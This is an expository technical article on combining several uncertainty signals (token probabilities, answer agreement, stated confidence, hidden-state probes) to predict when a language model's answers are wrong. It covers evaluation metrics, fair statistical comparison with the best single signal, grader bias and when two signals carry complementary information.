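# Combining several uncertainty signals to predict when a language model is wrong

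## The signals, the combined score and the measures of success

A large language model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to predict which answers are wrong from the model's output or inner workings, without looking the answers up. An uncertainty signal is a number for one answer that should rise or fall with the chance that the answer is correct. Most signals draw on one of four sources: the probabilities the model gave to its tokens (the words or pieces of words it writes one at a time), the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model states when asked, and the activations inside the network. A hybrid estimator merges two or more signals into one score, which a system can use to decide when to decline to answer, run an external check, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Wang and Zhang (2026) list these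 uses in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a review of methods that need only a model's text.

### One answer, four signals

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes the trivia question "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks?" The expected answer is David Seville. Suppose a model gives that answer in three tokens. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what each signal measures.

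A likelihood signal comes from the token probabilities. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Say the three chosen tokens had probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. Their product, 0.51, is the probability of the whole answer. As a score it has an awkward property: each further token multiplies it by a number below one, so a longer wording of the same answer scores lower. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, correct for this by taking the geometric mean over the L tokens:

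$$s_{\text{likelihood}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

Here that is the cube root of 0.513, or 0.80. They also test the lowest single token probability, 0.60 in the example, which makes sense if one token carries the fact. This score did very well on one set of open questions (NQ-Open) and came near the bottom on school mathematics (GSM8K). *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that when a model reasons before it answers, a researcher can build the score from the token probabilities of either the reasoning or the final answer.

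A consistency signal requires asking again. The tester puts the same question to the model m more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens (the setting that controls it is the temperature), and counts how many of the new answers match the original answer y:

$$s_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(\tilde{y}_j = y)$$

Suppose seven of ten new answers are "David Seville", two are "Ross Bagdasarian" and one is "Alvin". The share is 0.70. But David Seville was Ross Bagdasarian's stage name, so two of the other three answers are also right, and a comparison by meaning would give 0.90. Researchers usually make that comparison with a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether one text entails or contradicts another. In this case the classifier would have to recognize the stage name. Semantic entropy extends the idea by grouping all the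 answers by meaning. The basic weakness remains however the answers are compared, because a model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a perfect score.

Verbalized confidence is the percentage a model writes when prompted to state its confidence, so an answer of "95" gives a score of 95/100. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviews the usual complaints that models overstate their confidence and that the figures cluster on a few round numbers. The figure also depends on the prompt. Hsiao had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. New prompts included a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to reason before giving a verdict. These prompts cut the calibration error (defined below) from 8.9% to 3.8%.

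P(True) is a relative of verbalized confidence. A second prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true, and the score is the probability the model gives to the token "True", whatever it goes on to write. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a version with "Yes" and "No" that drops the probability of all other tokens:

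$$s_{\text{P(True)}} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, the P(True) score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. P(True) is the model's assessment of its own answer, but computing it requires access to token probabilities, as a likelihood signal does. It may also need a large model. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) found it mostly no better than random on two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and they suspect the models were too small.

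An internal-state signal skips the output. While the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden activations h. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe's weights w and offset b are first fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. The probe can read at different token positions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) fits probes at four, including the line break just after the answer. Suppose the probe returns 0.65 for the Chipmunks answer. Some internal-state signals need no training. EigenScore, one of the predictors in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), measures how spread out the last-layer activations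 at the end of each program are across several sampled programs, so it is also a consistency signal.

### Access and cost

| Signal | What the user must be able to read | Extra model calls per answer | Graded answers needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Share of samples that agree | Text | m (3 to 20 in the studies here) | No |
| Stated percentage | Text | None if asked along with the answer, one if asked afterwards | No |
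| P(True) | Token probabilities | One | No |
| Linear probe | Hidden activations, which in practice means having the weights | None | Yes |

The number of samples determines most of the computation required. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* uses three, Bouchard and Chauhan use fifteen, and Xia and colleagues use twenty, so in the last case the model writes twenty-one answers to score one. Bouchard and Chauhan note that fewer would be enough in practice. The computation grows fastest for agents, which are models that act over many steps. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), sampling at every step is rarely acceptable when the agent must respond interactively.

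Access has become the tighter limit for the leading commercial models, which users can reach only through a programming interface (API). Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned token probabilities, and that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but no longer at 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT models returned them up to GPT-5.4, the newest that Hsiao tested. The documentation of AI SDK, a software kit for calling models from code, now lists token probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and later. It also lists temperature as unsupported, so a tester can sample GPT-6 repeatedly but cannot choose how much the samples vary.

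Token probabilities are still available elsewhere. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a watermarking paper that surveys such interfaces, lists DeepSeek, a hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi, and at least one open-source engine for running models locally. The commercial interfaces often return at most the 20 most likely tokens per position. This is enough for the length-normalized probability, which needs only the chosen token, but measures computed over the whole vocabulary can only be approximated. In late 2026, a hybrid for the newest closed models can therefore use only stated confidence and agreement, while anyone running an open-weight model can use all four kinds of signal.

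### The hybrid estimator

The rule that merges the signals is the combiner. Bouchard and Chauhan use a weighted average of K signals for the same answer,

$$s_{\text{hybrid}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

and choose the weights on a set of graded answers. The Chipmunks answer scored 0.80 for likelihood, 0.70 for agreement, 0.95 for stated confidence and 0.65 on the probe. With equal weights the hybrid score is 0.78. A product of the four would be 0.35, and a trained classifier could return something else again. None of these figures is yet a probability that the answer is right. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, either: if a model states 90 to 100 percent for everything, its stated confidence hardly moves the average, and the other signals settle the ranking.

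Bouchard and Chauhan call their weighted average an ensemble, but in machine learning that word more often refers to a group of models. An ensemble of models combines the answers or judgments of different models, as when a panel of small language models votes on whether a response is correct, while a hybrid estimator combines several uncertainty signals for a single model's answer. The two also differ in the computation and memory they need. Vashurin and colleagues note that ensembles are a very strong baseline for classification, but running one means repeating the computation and storing several sets of weights. Wang and Zhang put hybrid methods and multi-agent methods in separate classes.

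Like "ensemble", "hybrid" has no settled meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) calls semantic entropy a hybrid because its original form uses both token probabilities and agreement. Vashurin and colleagues classify the same method under sample diversity. Any claim that hybrids perform best therefore depends on which classification is used.

### AUROC, PRR and ECE

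All the measures of success depend on grades for the model's answers. In the simplest case, each answer gets a 1 for correct or a 0 for wrong, based on an exact match with a reference, a test of equivalent meaning or the judgment of another language model. These grades can be wrong. Vashurin and colleagues point out that an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not" would score highly on a metric that counts overlapping words. A signal that correctly flagged that answer as doubtful would then be penalized.

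AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Only the pair 0.4 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair, which is one reason why round-number confidence, which produces many ties, does badly on this measure.

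Real values are often much lower than in the toy case. Xia and colleagues tested a dozen signals on German-to-English translation with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. P(True) had the highest AUROC, at 0.688. Confidence stated in a second turn reached 0.529, and perplexity, a likelihood signal, was below chance at 0.479. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that when the answers to all questions are pooled, a probe can achieve a high value just by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

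PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, follows one practical use of the score: reject the least certain answers and see how good the rest are. In the toy case, rejecting from the lowest score upwards, the share of correct answers among those that remain goes 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1.00, 1.00. The dip comes from the correct answer at 0.4, which goes out before the wrong one at 0.7. A perfect score (the "oracle") would reject the three wrong answers first and give 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00. Random rejection stays at 0.50 on average. Vashurin and colleagues compare the areas under these three curves:

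$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Adding up the heights above 0.50 at the six steps gives 1.52 for the signal and 1.85 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.82. Random rejection would score 0, and a signal that rejects the good answers first would score below 0. PRR has one clear advantage over AUROC, which is that it accepts graded quality. A translation can be 70% good, but to compute an AUROC, someone has to set a threshold for counting it as correct. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have set that threshold arbitrarily, which makes results hard to compare. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still uses PRR as its main measure.

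Both measures look only at order. Calibration is the separate requirement that the number itself be right: among answers with a score of 0.8, Wang and Zhang explain, about 80% should be correct. ECE, the expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and observed accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the n answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\right|$$

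With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its mean score is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.67. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.33. The gaps between mean score and accuracy are 0.13 and 0.03, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08.

If every score is halved, the correct answers have 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The same eight of the nine pairs are in order, so AUROC is still 0.89 and PRR still 0.82. But all six answers now fall in the lower bin, with a mean score of 0.275 against an accuracy of 0.50, and the ECE rises to 0.225. A system that blocks everything below 0.5 would block all six. A score of 0.5 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated here, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would not help in choosing between answers. ECE also depends on the bins, and putting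 the original six scores into a single bin lowers it from 0.08 to 0.05. A hybrid can improve the ranking and leave the calibration poor, but separate methods exist for correcting the calibration afterwards.

### What the evidence has to settle

Averaging a signal with a copy of itself changes nothing, so the signals must carry different information for averaging to help. If a second signal gives the three correct answers above scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and the three wrong ones 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, it also orders eight of the nine pairs correctly on its own. The averages of the two signals are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.60 for the correct answers and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20 for the wrong ones, which puts all nine pairs in the right order. The average does better only because the two signals misorder different pairs. This property is called complementarity, the degree to which one signal helps predict correctness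 once another is known.

There is some reason to expect the signals to complement each other in real models. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that activations just after the answer explain much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. This is evidence about where stated confidence comes from, and the extra component need not track correctness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* provides more direct evidence. Adding stated confidence to a predictor that already had the token probabilities and the correctness of the first answer raised its AUROC from 0.766 to 0.865. However, the predictor's target was how the model would respond when asked to verify its answer, rather than whether the answer was right.

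The natural baseline for measuring the gain from a combined score is the best single signal, since a hybrid that beats the average of its parts but loses to the strongest only adds computation. The comparison also depends on which data was used to choose that best signal, and it should account for the extra computation. A small rise in AUROC may be worth having when the second signal is a stated percentage, but much less so when it requires generating twenty more answers.

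A gain from combining signals in one setting may not hold in another, because the usefulness of each signal varies with the task and the length of the answer. Xia and colleagues found that, with the same model, stated confidence was the best signal on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA but among the weaker ones on TriviaQA. In tests by Vashurin and colleagues, the plain probability of the answer had a PRR of 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on outputs of more than 210, while one of the better agreement scores went only from 0.64 to 0.63. Weights tuned on short answers would therefore rely too much on the probability when answers are long. Agents add a further difficulty because they produce a sequence of actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a counterexample that scores can be well calibrated at every step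 and still be inaccurate for the run as a whole.

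## Setting up a fair comparison with the best single signal

A claimed gain is the hybrid's AUROC (or PRR) minus that of the best single signal. Both scores depend on choices the tester makes, and mistakes in those choices can create a false gain or hide a real one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. For each question, store one answer together with everything the signals need: token probabilities, further samples, stated confidence, activations. All signals must score that same answer.
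2. Grade every stored answer without looking at the signals, and have people check some of the grades.
3. Split the questions at random into a fitting part and a test part. Questions that belong together, such as several about one passage, go into the same part.
4. Make every choice on the fitting part: which single signal is the baseline, which signals enter the hybrid, how to rescale them, which combiner to use and with what weights.
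5. Freeze both scores, compute their AUROCs on the test part, and report the difference with an interval.

With only a few hundred graded answers, setting half aside leaves few to work with. The usual alternative is nested cross-validation. The tester divides the answers into, say, five folds, makes all the choices of step 4 on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. For any tuning, the tester splits the four folds again. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tried nested cross-validation on artificial data with no difference between the classes, so any apparent skill beyond luck had to come from the tuning.

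When the part of the data used for fitting is small, the tester will sometimes pick a signal that isn't really the best. The comparison is still fair, since anyone deploying a single signal runs the same risk, but some of the hybrid's gain then comes from not having to choose. A second baseline, a single signal chosen before the data came in, helps separate that gain from the gain due to combining signals.

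### Choosing on the test set

Suppose a tester skips step 4, computes the AUROC of 12 signals on the test answers and takes the highest as the baseline. The size of the resulting error follows from the standard error of an AUROC. For a true value A, with n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, a common approximation is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}$$

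With 300 test answers, half of them wrong, and A = 0.75, this gives 17.75 / 22,500, or a standard error of about 0.028. The largest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. So if all 12 signals have a true AUROC of 0.75 and their errors are independent, the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.75 + 1.63 × 0.028, or roughly 0.80. A hybrid with a true AUROC of 0.79 would then appear worse than the best signal, even though its true AUROC is 0.04 higher.

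Choosing among combiners on the test set has the opposite effect and favors the hybrid. For example, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, list the best of 19 signals and, below it, 17 versions of a combiner. A reader who picks the top version has selected on the test data. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the bias from reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants, partly on gene-expression data that they had randomly permuted. Similarly, shuffling the grades and rerunning the whole selection shows how far above 0.5 the winner can score by chance.

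Correlation between the signals reduces the inflation. If a test set happens to contain easy cases, the AUROCs of similar signals all rise together, so none pulls ahead. When every pair of AUROC estimates has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.75 the best of 12 would show about 0.77 instead of 0.80, and 12 copies of one signal would show no inflation. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 3,000 test cases. The best observed accuracy averaged 91.7% when the classifiers were independent and 91.4% when pairs of them had a correlation of 0.36, which is close to what the formula predicts. Twelve real signals will usually include several variants of one idea, so 0.80 is probably near the upper end.

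Selecting the best combiner as well as the best single signal doesn't cancel out the advantage from luck, because combiners built from the same signals are closely correlated. The best of five combiners with a correlation of 0.9 gains only about 0.01 from luck, while the best of 12 independent signals gains 0.046. This puts the combiner at a disadvantage of about 0.035.

A larger test set helps, but the size of the smaller group, right or wrong answers, limits how much. With 3,000 answers, half of them wrong, the best of 12 signals gains 0.014. In another simulation by Møllersen and Holsbø, with 1,000 independent classifiers and a true AUROC of 0.90, the best one scored 0.956 on average because only 51 of the 3,000 cases belonged to the smaller class. A model that rarely errs creates the same imbalance.

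### Testing the difference on the same answers

Selection aside, a gain of 0.04 on 300 answers could still be luck. Treating the two AUROCs as if they came from separate experiments gives the difference a standard error of 0.028 × √2, or 0.040, and the gain would be one standard error. But both scores rank the same answers, so much of the luck is common to both and drops out of the difference:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2}$$

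where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. At r = 0.8 the standard error falls to 0.018 and the same gain is 2.25 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired analysis wherever practicable for comparing the average scores of two models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the added statistical power as free.

If a score is an average over questions, the tester can run a simple test on the per-question differences. This doesn't work for AUROC, which is a share of pairs of answers, so the tester uses a paired bootstrap instead. The tester draws 300 answers from the test part with replacement, computes the difference between the two AUROCs on that draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. If questions come in related groups, the tester draws whole groups instead of individual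 answers.

DeLong's test does the same job with a formula. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, examined it for a similar medical question, whether adding a biomarker to a set improves diagnosis. With two fixed scores and fresh test data, the test found a difference where there was none in about 5% of their simulations, as it should. Earlier simulations that made it look far too cautious had trained and tested the models on the same data, which Chen and colleagues call a misuse. Comparing several hybrids with the baseline also requires a correction for the number of comparisons, as Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out for model leaderboards in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*.

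### The same number of samples for both sides

A hybrid that includes agreement needs at least two samples. If the baseline uses only one, the comparison mixes the effect of combining signals with the effect of extra computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports results that separate the two effects. On mathematics, the average of stated confidence and agreement reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, compared with 0.713 for stated confidence from one sample. This difference is the paper's headline gain of 12.9 points. With two samples, stated confidence averaged over those that gave the majority answer reached 0.734, so the gain from combining at the same number of samples is 10.8 points. The same correction reduces the gain in the other sciences from 6.4 points to 4.4.

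The benefit of extra samples varies too much to correct for it with a standard discount. Xiong, Santilli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, found that methods needing several samples beat single-sample methods by at most 0.02 in AUROC in over 65% of their settings. In the mathematics tests by Del and colleagues, going from one sample to eight raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.10.

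The graded answer in that study is the majority answer, which can change with the number of samples, so the set of right and wrong answers can change too. Grading one fixed answer and using the other samples only for the signals avoids this. The study's error bars come from redrawing the samples for a fixed set of questions, so they measure how much the result would vary if the model answered the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with new questions.

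### Errors in the grades

All of this takes the grades as correct. If a grader flips each grade at random with probability p, then according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p$$

If 10% of the grades are flipped at random, a single signal with a true score of 0.75 has a measured score of 0.70, and a hybrid with a true score of 0.80 has a measured score of 0.74. The hybrid's gain therefore shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04. Random errors of this kind can hide a small gain, but on average they can't create one.

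Real graders differ by more than random noise. When *The Alignment Tax* (2026) regraded the same 790 questions with a language model instead of a word-overlap rule, the share of correct answers rose from 25.9% to 54.6%. Its main signal's AUROC moved only from 0.571 to 0.599, but other signals can move much further, so a tester could also pick the grader that favors a particular signal. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately for each of 14 signals. The lowest token probability was among the top three signals in 12.5% of cases under their reference grading and in 50% under the most favorable grader.

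Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately under several language-model judges and average the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation that the choice of judge adds. People should also grade a subset of the answers, so that the tester can estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this.

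### Length bias in signals and graders

Grading errors do the most damage when they depend on something the signals also measure. Answer length is the best-documented example. ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference, in order, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both texts. For the Chipmunks question, the reference is "David Seville". The correct answer "The man behind The Chipmunks was David Seville, the stage name of Ross Bagdasarian" shares two words with the reference and scores 4/16, or 0.25, so the grader marks it wrong at the usual thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5. The wrong answer "David Bowie" scores higher, at 0.5, because it is shorter.

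*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this distorts comparisons between signals. The study covered every combination of eight signals, seven graders, four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The graders ranged from word overlap through similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to language-model judges. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed best with their grades. The ranking of the signals changed with the grader, and the plain probability of the answer, perplexity and trained probes moved most. Length alone, used as a signal, was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the language-model judges.

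This happens because the plain probability and ROUGE-L both give long answers lower scores, so the probability predicts the grader's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that grading errors independent of a signal pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but preserve the ranking of signals in expectation, while errors correlated with a signal can change the ranking.

A combiner can score higher by exploiting a grader's bias against long answers, without any better information about correctness. For example, a test set might contain 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, with half of each group long. The grader marks every long answer wrong and grades every short one correctly. An agreement signal is 1 for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, regardless of length, and 0 for the rest. A brevity signal is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones. The combiner takes the unweighted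 average of the two signals.

| Score | AUROC under the biased grader | AUROC under true grades |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Brevity | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Average of the two | 0.900 | 0.725 |

The hybrid seems to beat the best single signal by 0.067, but it is actually 0.075 worse than agreement alone. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because the same grader marked both the training and test answers. With enough answers, the apparent gain would even be significant in a paired bootstrap. A trained combiner is more vulnerable to grading errors than an average, because it fits its weights to the grades.

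Answer length can still sometimes help predict errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found large distortions from ROUGE: for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when a language-model judge replaced ROUGE. But even under that judge, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets, above EigenScore's 0.694, and wrong answers tended to be longer. In the Apple study, by contrast, length ranked last under the judges. This may be partly because the prompts in that study asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary.

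The relationship between answer length and quality also depends on the task. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K falls as answers get longer, while translation quality hardly depends on length. They also found that perplexity still varies with length despite its normalization. Their correction fits a straight line to the signal's values against length and keeps only the residuals. Where quality does change with length, they add that trend back.

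The simplest safeguard for a hybrid is to include length among the candidate single signals, and then to compare the hybrid with the best single signal plus length. If the gain disappears, the other signals added little besides length. Language-model judges reduce the length problem but may share other biases with the signals. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style might link a judge's errors to stated confidence, and they warn that using one model both as the judge and as part of the signal could inflate the result.

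## Testing whether two signals carry different information

A fair test can show that a hybrid beat the best single signal, but not where the gain came from or how large a gain was possible. For two signals, a simple model gives a rough answer from three numbers: how well each signal separates correct from wrong answers, and how strongly the two correlate among answers with the same grade.

### The largest gain two signals allow

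Suppose a signal's scores follow one normal distribution among the correct answers and another among the wrong ones, with the same spread in both. Take that spread (the standard deviation) as the unit, and let d be the distance between the two means. If a tester draws one correct and one wrong answer, the difference between their scores has mean d and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two draws add up. The correct answer therefore has the higher score with probability

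$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a separation d of 0.36, an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.19.

Now take two such signals with separations d₁ and d₂. Let r be their within-class correlation, meaning the correlation among the correct answers alone, which the model assumes to be the same among the wrong answers alone. A mix with weights w₁ and w₂ has its means w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ apart and a variance of w₁² + w₂² + 2rw₁w₂, so its separation is

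$$d = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 r w_1 w_2}}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best weights, up to a common factor, and putting them back gives the best separation:

$$w_1 \propto d_1 - r d_2, \qquad w_2 \propto d_2 - r d_1, \qquad d^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}$$

Under these assumptions no other combiner can rank the answers better, so the formula is a ceiling for trained classifiers too.

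| AUROC of the two signals | Within-class correlation r | AUROC with equal weights | AUROC with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Combining two equally good signals can raise AUROC by 0.08 if they are independent within each class (r = 0), but a correlation of 0.5 removes more than half of that gain. When the signals are unequal, a plain average can score worse than the better signal alone. At r = 0, averaging a signal at 0.80 with one at 0.60 gives 0.78, even though the weaker signal contains new information. The best weights, roughly 77% and 23%, improve on the better signal by only 0.01. For equal weights to beat a signal at 0.80, the second signal needs an AUROC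 of at least 0.64 if r = 0 and 0.73 if r = 0.5.

The last two rows follow from the best weight for the weaker signal, which is proportional to d₂ − rd₁. This weight is zero when r = d₂/d₁, here 0.30, and the weaker signal then adds nothing. At higher r the weight is negative and the gain returns, because the weaker signal now mainly measures the noise in the stronger one, and subtracting it removes some of that noise. In this way, a signal that is useless alone (AUROC 0.50) could raise another's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 if r were 0.6. Answer length can do this for perplexity, and the length correction described earlier is a subtraction of this kind. A weighted average that doesn't allow negative weights, such as the one Bouchard and Chauhan use, can't benefit from this effect.

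The formula matches simulations in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* (Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket, 2017) of a disease with two risk factors whose separations were 0.5 and 1. Both give an AUROC of 0.770 at a within-class correlation of 0.2, 0.777 at 0.1 and 0.795 at −0.1. Real uncertainty signals fit the formula's assumptions of normal shape and equal spread less well. Agreement among ten samples violates both, because it can take only eleven values and is often close to its maximum for most of the correct answers. A medical study, *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, reports that linear combinations become less effective as the two groups' covariances diverge. The formula is therefore better for judging whether a claimed gain is plausible than for predicting the gain.

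### Why the overall correlation is weak evidence

Researchers often support a claim of complementarity by reporting the correlation between two signals across all answers. That number mixes r with something else. Any two signals that both work are higher on correct answers and lower on wrong ones, so they correlate even if they have nothing else in common. With a share π of correct answers, the overall correlation is

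$$\rho = \frac{r + \pi(1-\pi)\,d_1 d_2}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,d_1^2\right)\left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,d_2^2\right)}}$$

The overall correlation between two signals does not show how much combining them will help. On a test set where half the answers are correct, two signals that each have an AUROC of 0.90 and are independent within each class have an overall correlation of 0.45, and their best combination reaches 0.965. Signals with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60 and a within-class correlation of 0.43 also have an overall correlation of 0.45, but their best combination improves on the stronger signal by only 0.002. A low overall correlation can be just as misleading, since a random number is uncorrelated with any signal but adds no information about whether an answer is correct.

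Kundu and colleagues found that overall and within-class correlation can move the AUROC in opposite directions. When they fixed each predictor's regression weight and raised the overall correlation from −0.2 to 0.4, the AUROC rose from 0.639 to 0.676, because each predictor gained some of the other's separation between the classes. The AUROC fell when they instead fixed the group means and raised the within-class correlation. Del and colleagues report that as the number of samples increases, the rank correlation between stated confidence and agreement rises and the hybrid's gain shrinks. Part of that rise in correlation could come from both signals getting better at predicting errors.

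### Tests on graded answers

The simplest improvement is to compute the correlation separately for correct and wrong answers. With these correlations and the two AUROCs, the formula gives a rough ceiling. If the correlations differ a lot, the one among wrong answers matters more because it indicates whether the signals miss the same errors.

Some of the within-class correlation will come from question difficulty, since hard questions tend to lower every signal, even on correct answers. Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question removes this effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this with 237 pairs, using only the first 48 tokens of each answer. A probe on the hidden states picked the correct answer in 71% of the pairs, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same tokens did so in 76%. Across questions, once both baselines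 included difficulty, the hidden states improved on the text classifier by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050. In this case the text already contained most of what the probe could read from the activations.

A regression tests added value directly. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, define the question for medicine: a new predictor provides additional information only if it is associated with the outcome given the existing predictors. For two uncertainty signals the tester fits

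$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2$$

and tests whether b₂ is zero. Under the normal model, b₁ and b₂ are proportional to the best weights above, so b₂ vanishes exactly where the second signal stops helping. This test is also sensitive. In simulations with 500 patients, Vickers and colleagues added a weak second predictor (a separation of 0.2, or an AUROC of about 0.56) to an equally weak first one. The regression test detected it in 60% of the runs. Comparing the two models' AUROCs on the data used to fit them detected it in 12%. This is the reuse of data that Chen and colleagues call a misuse. Done properly, the two methods fit together well: the regression on the fitting part shows whether the second signal adds anything, and the AUROC difference on the test part shows how much. Both are necessary, because with enough answers even a useless-sized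 effect becomes significant.

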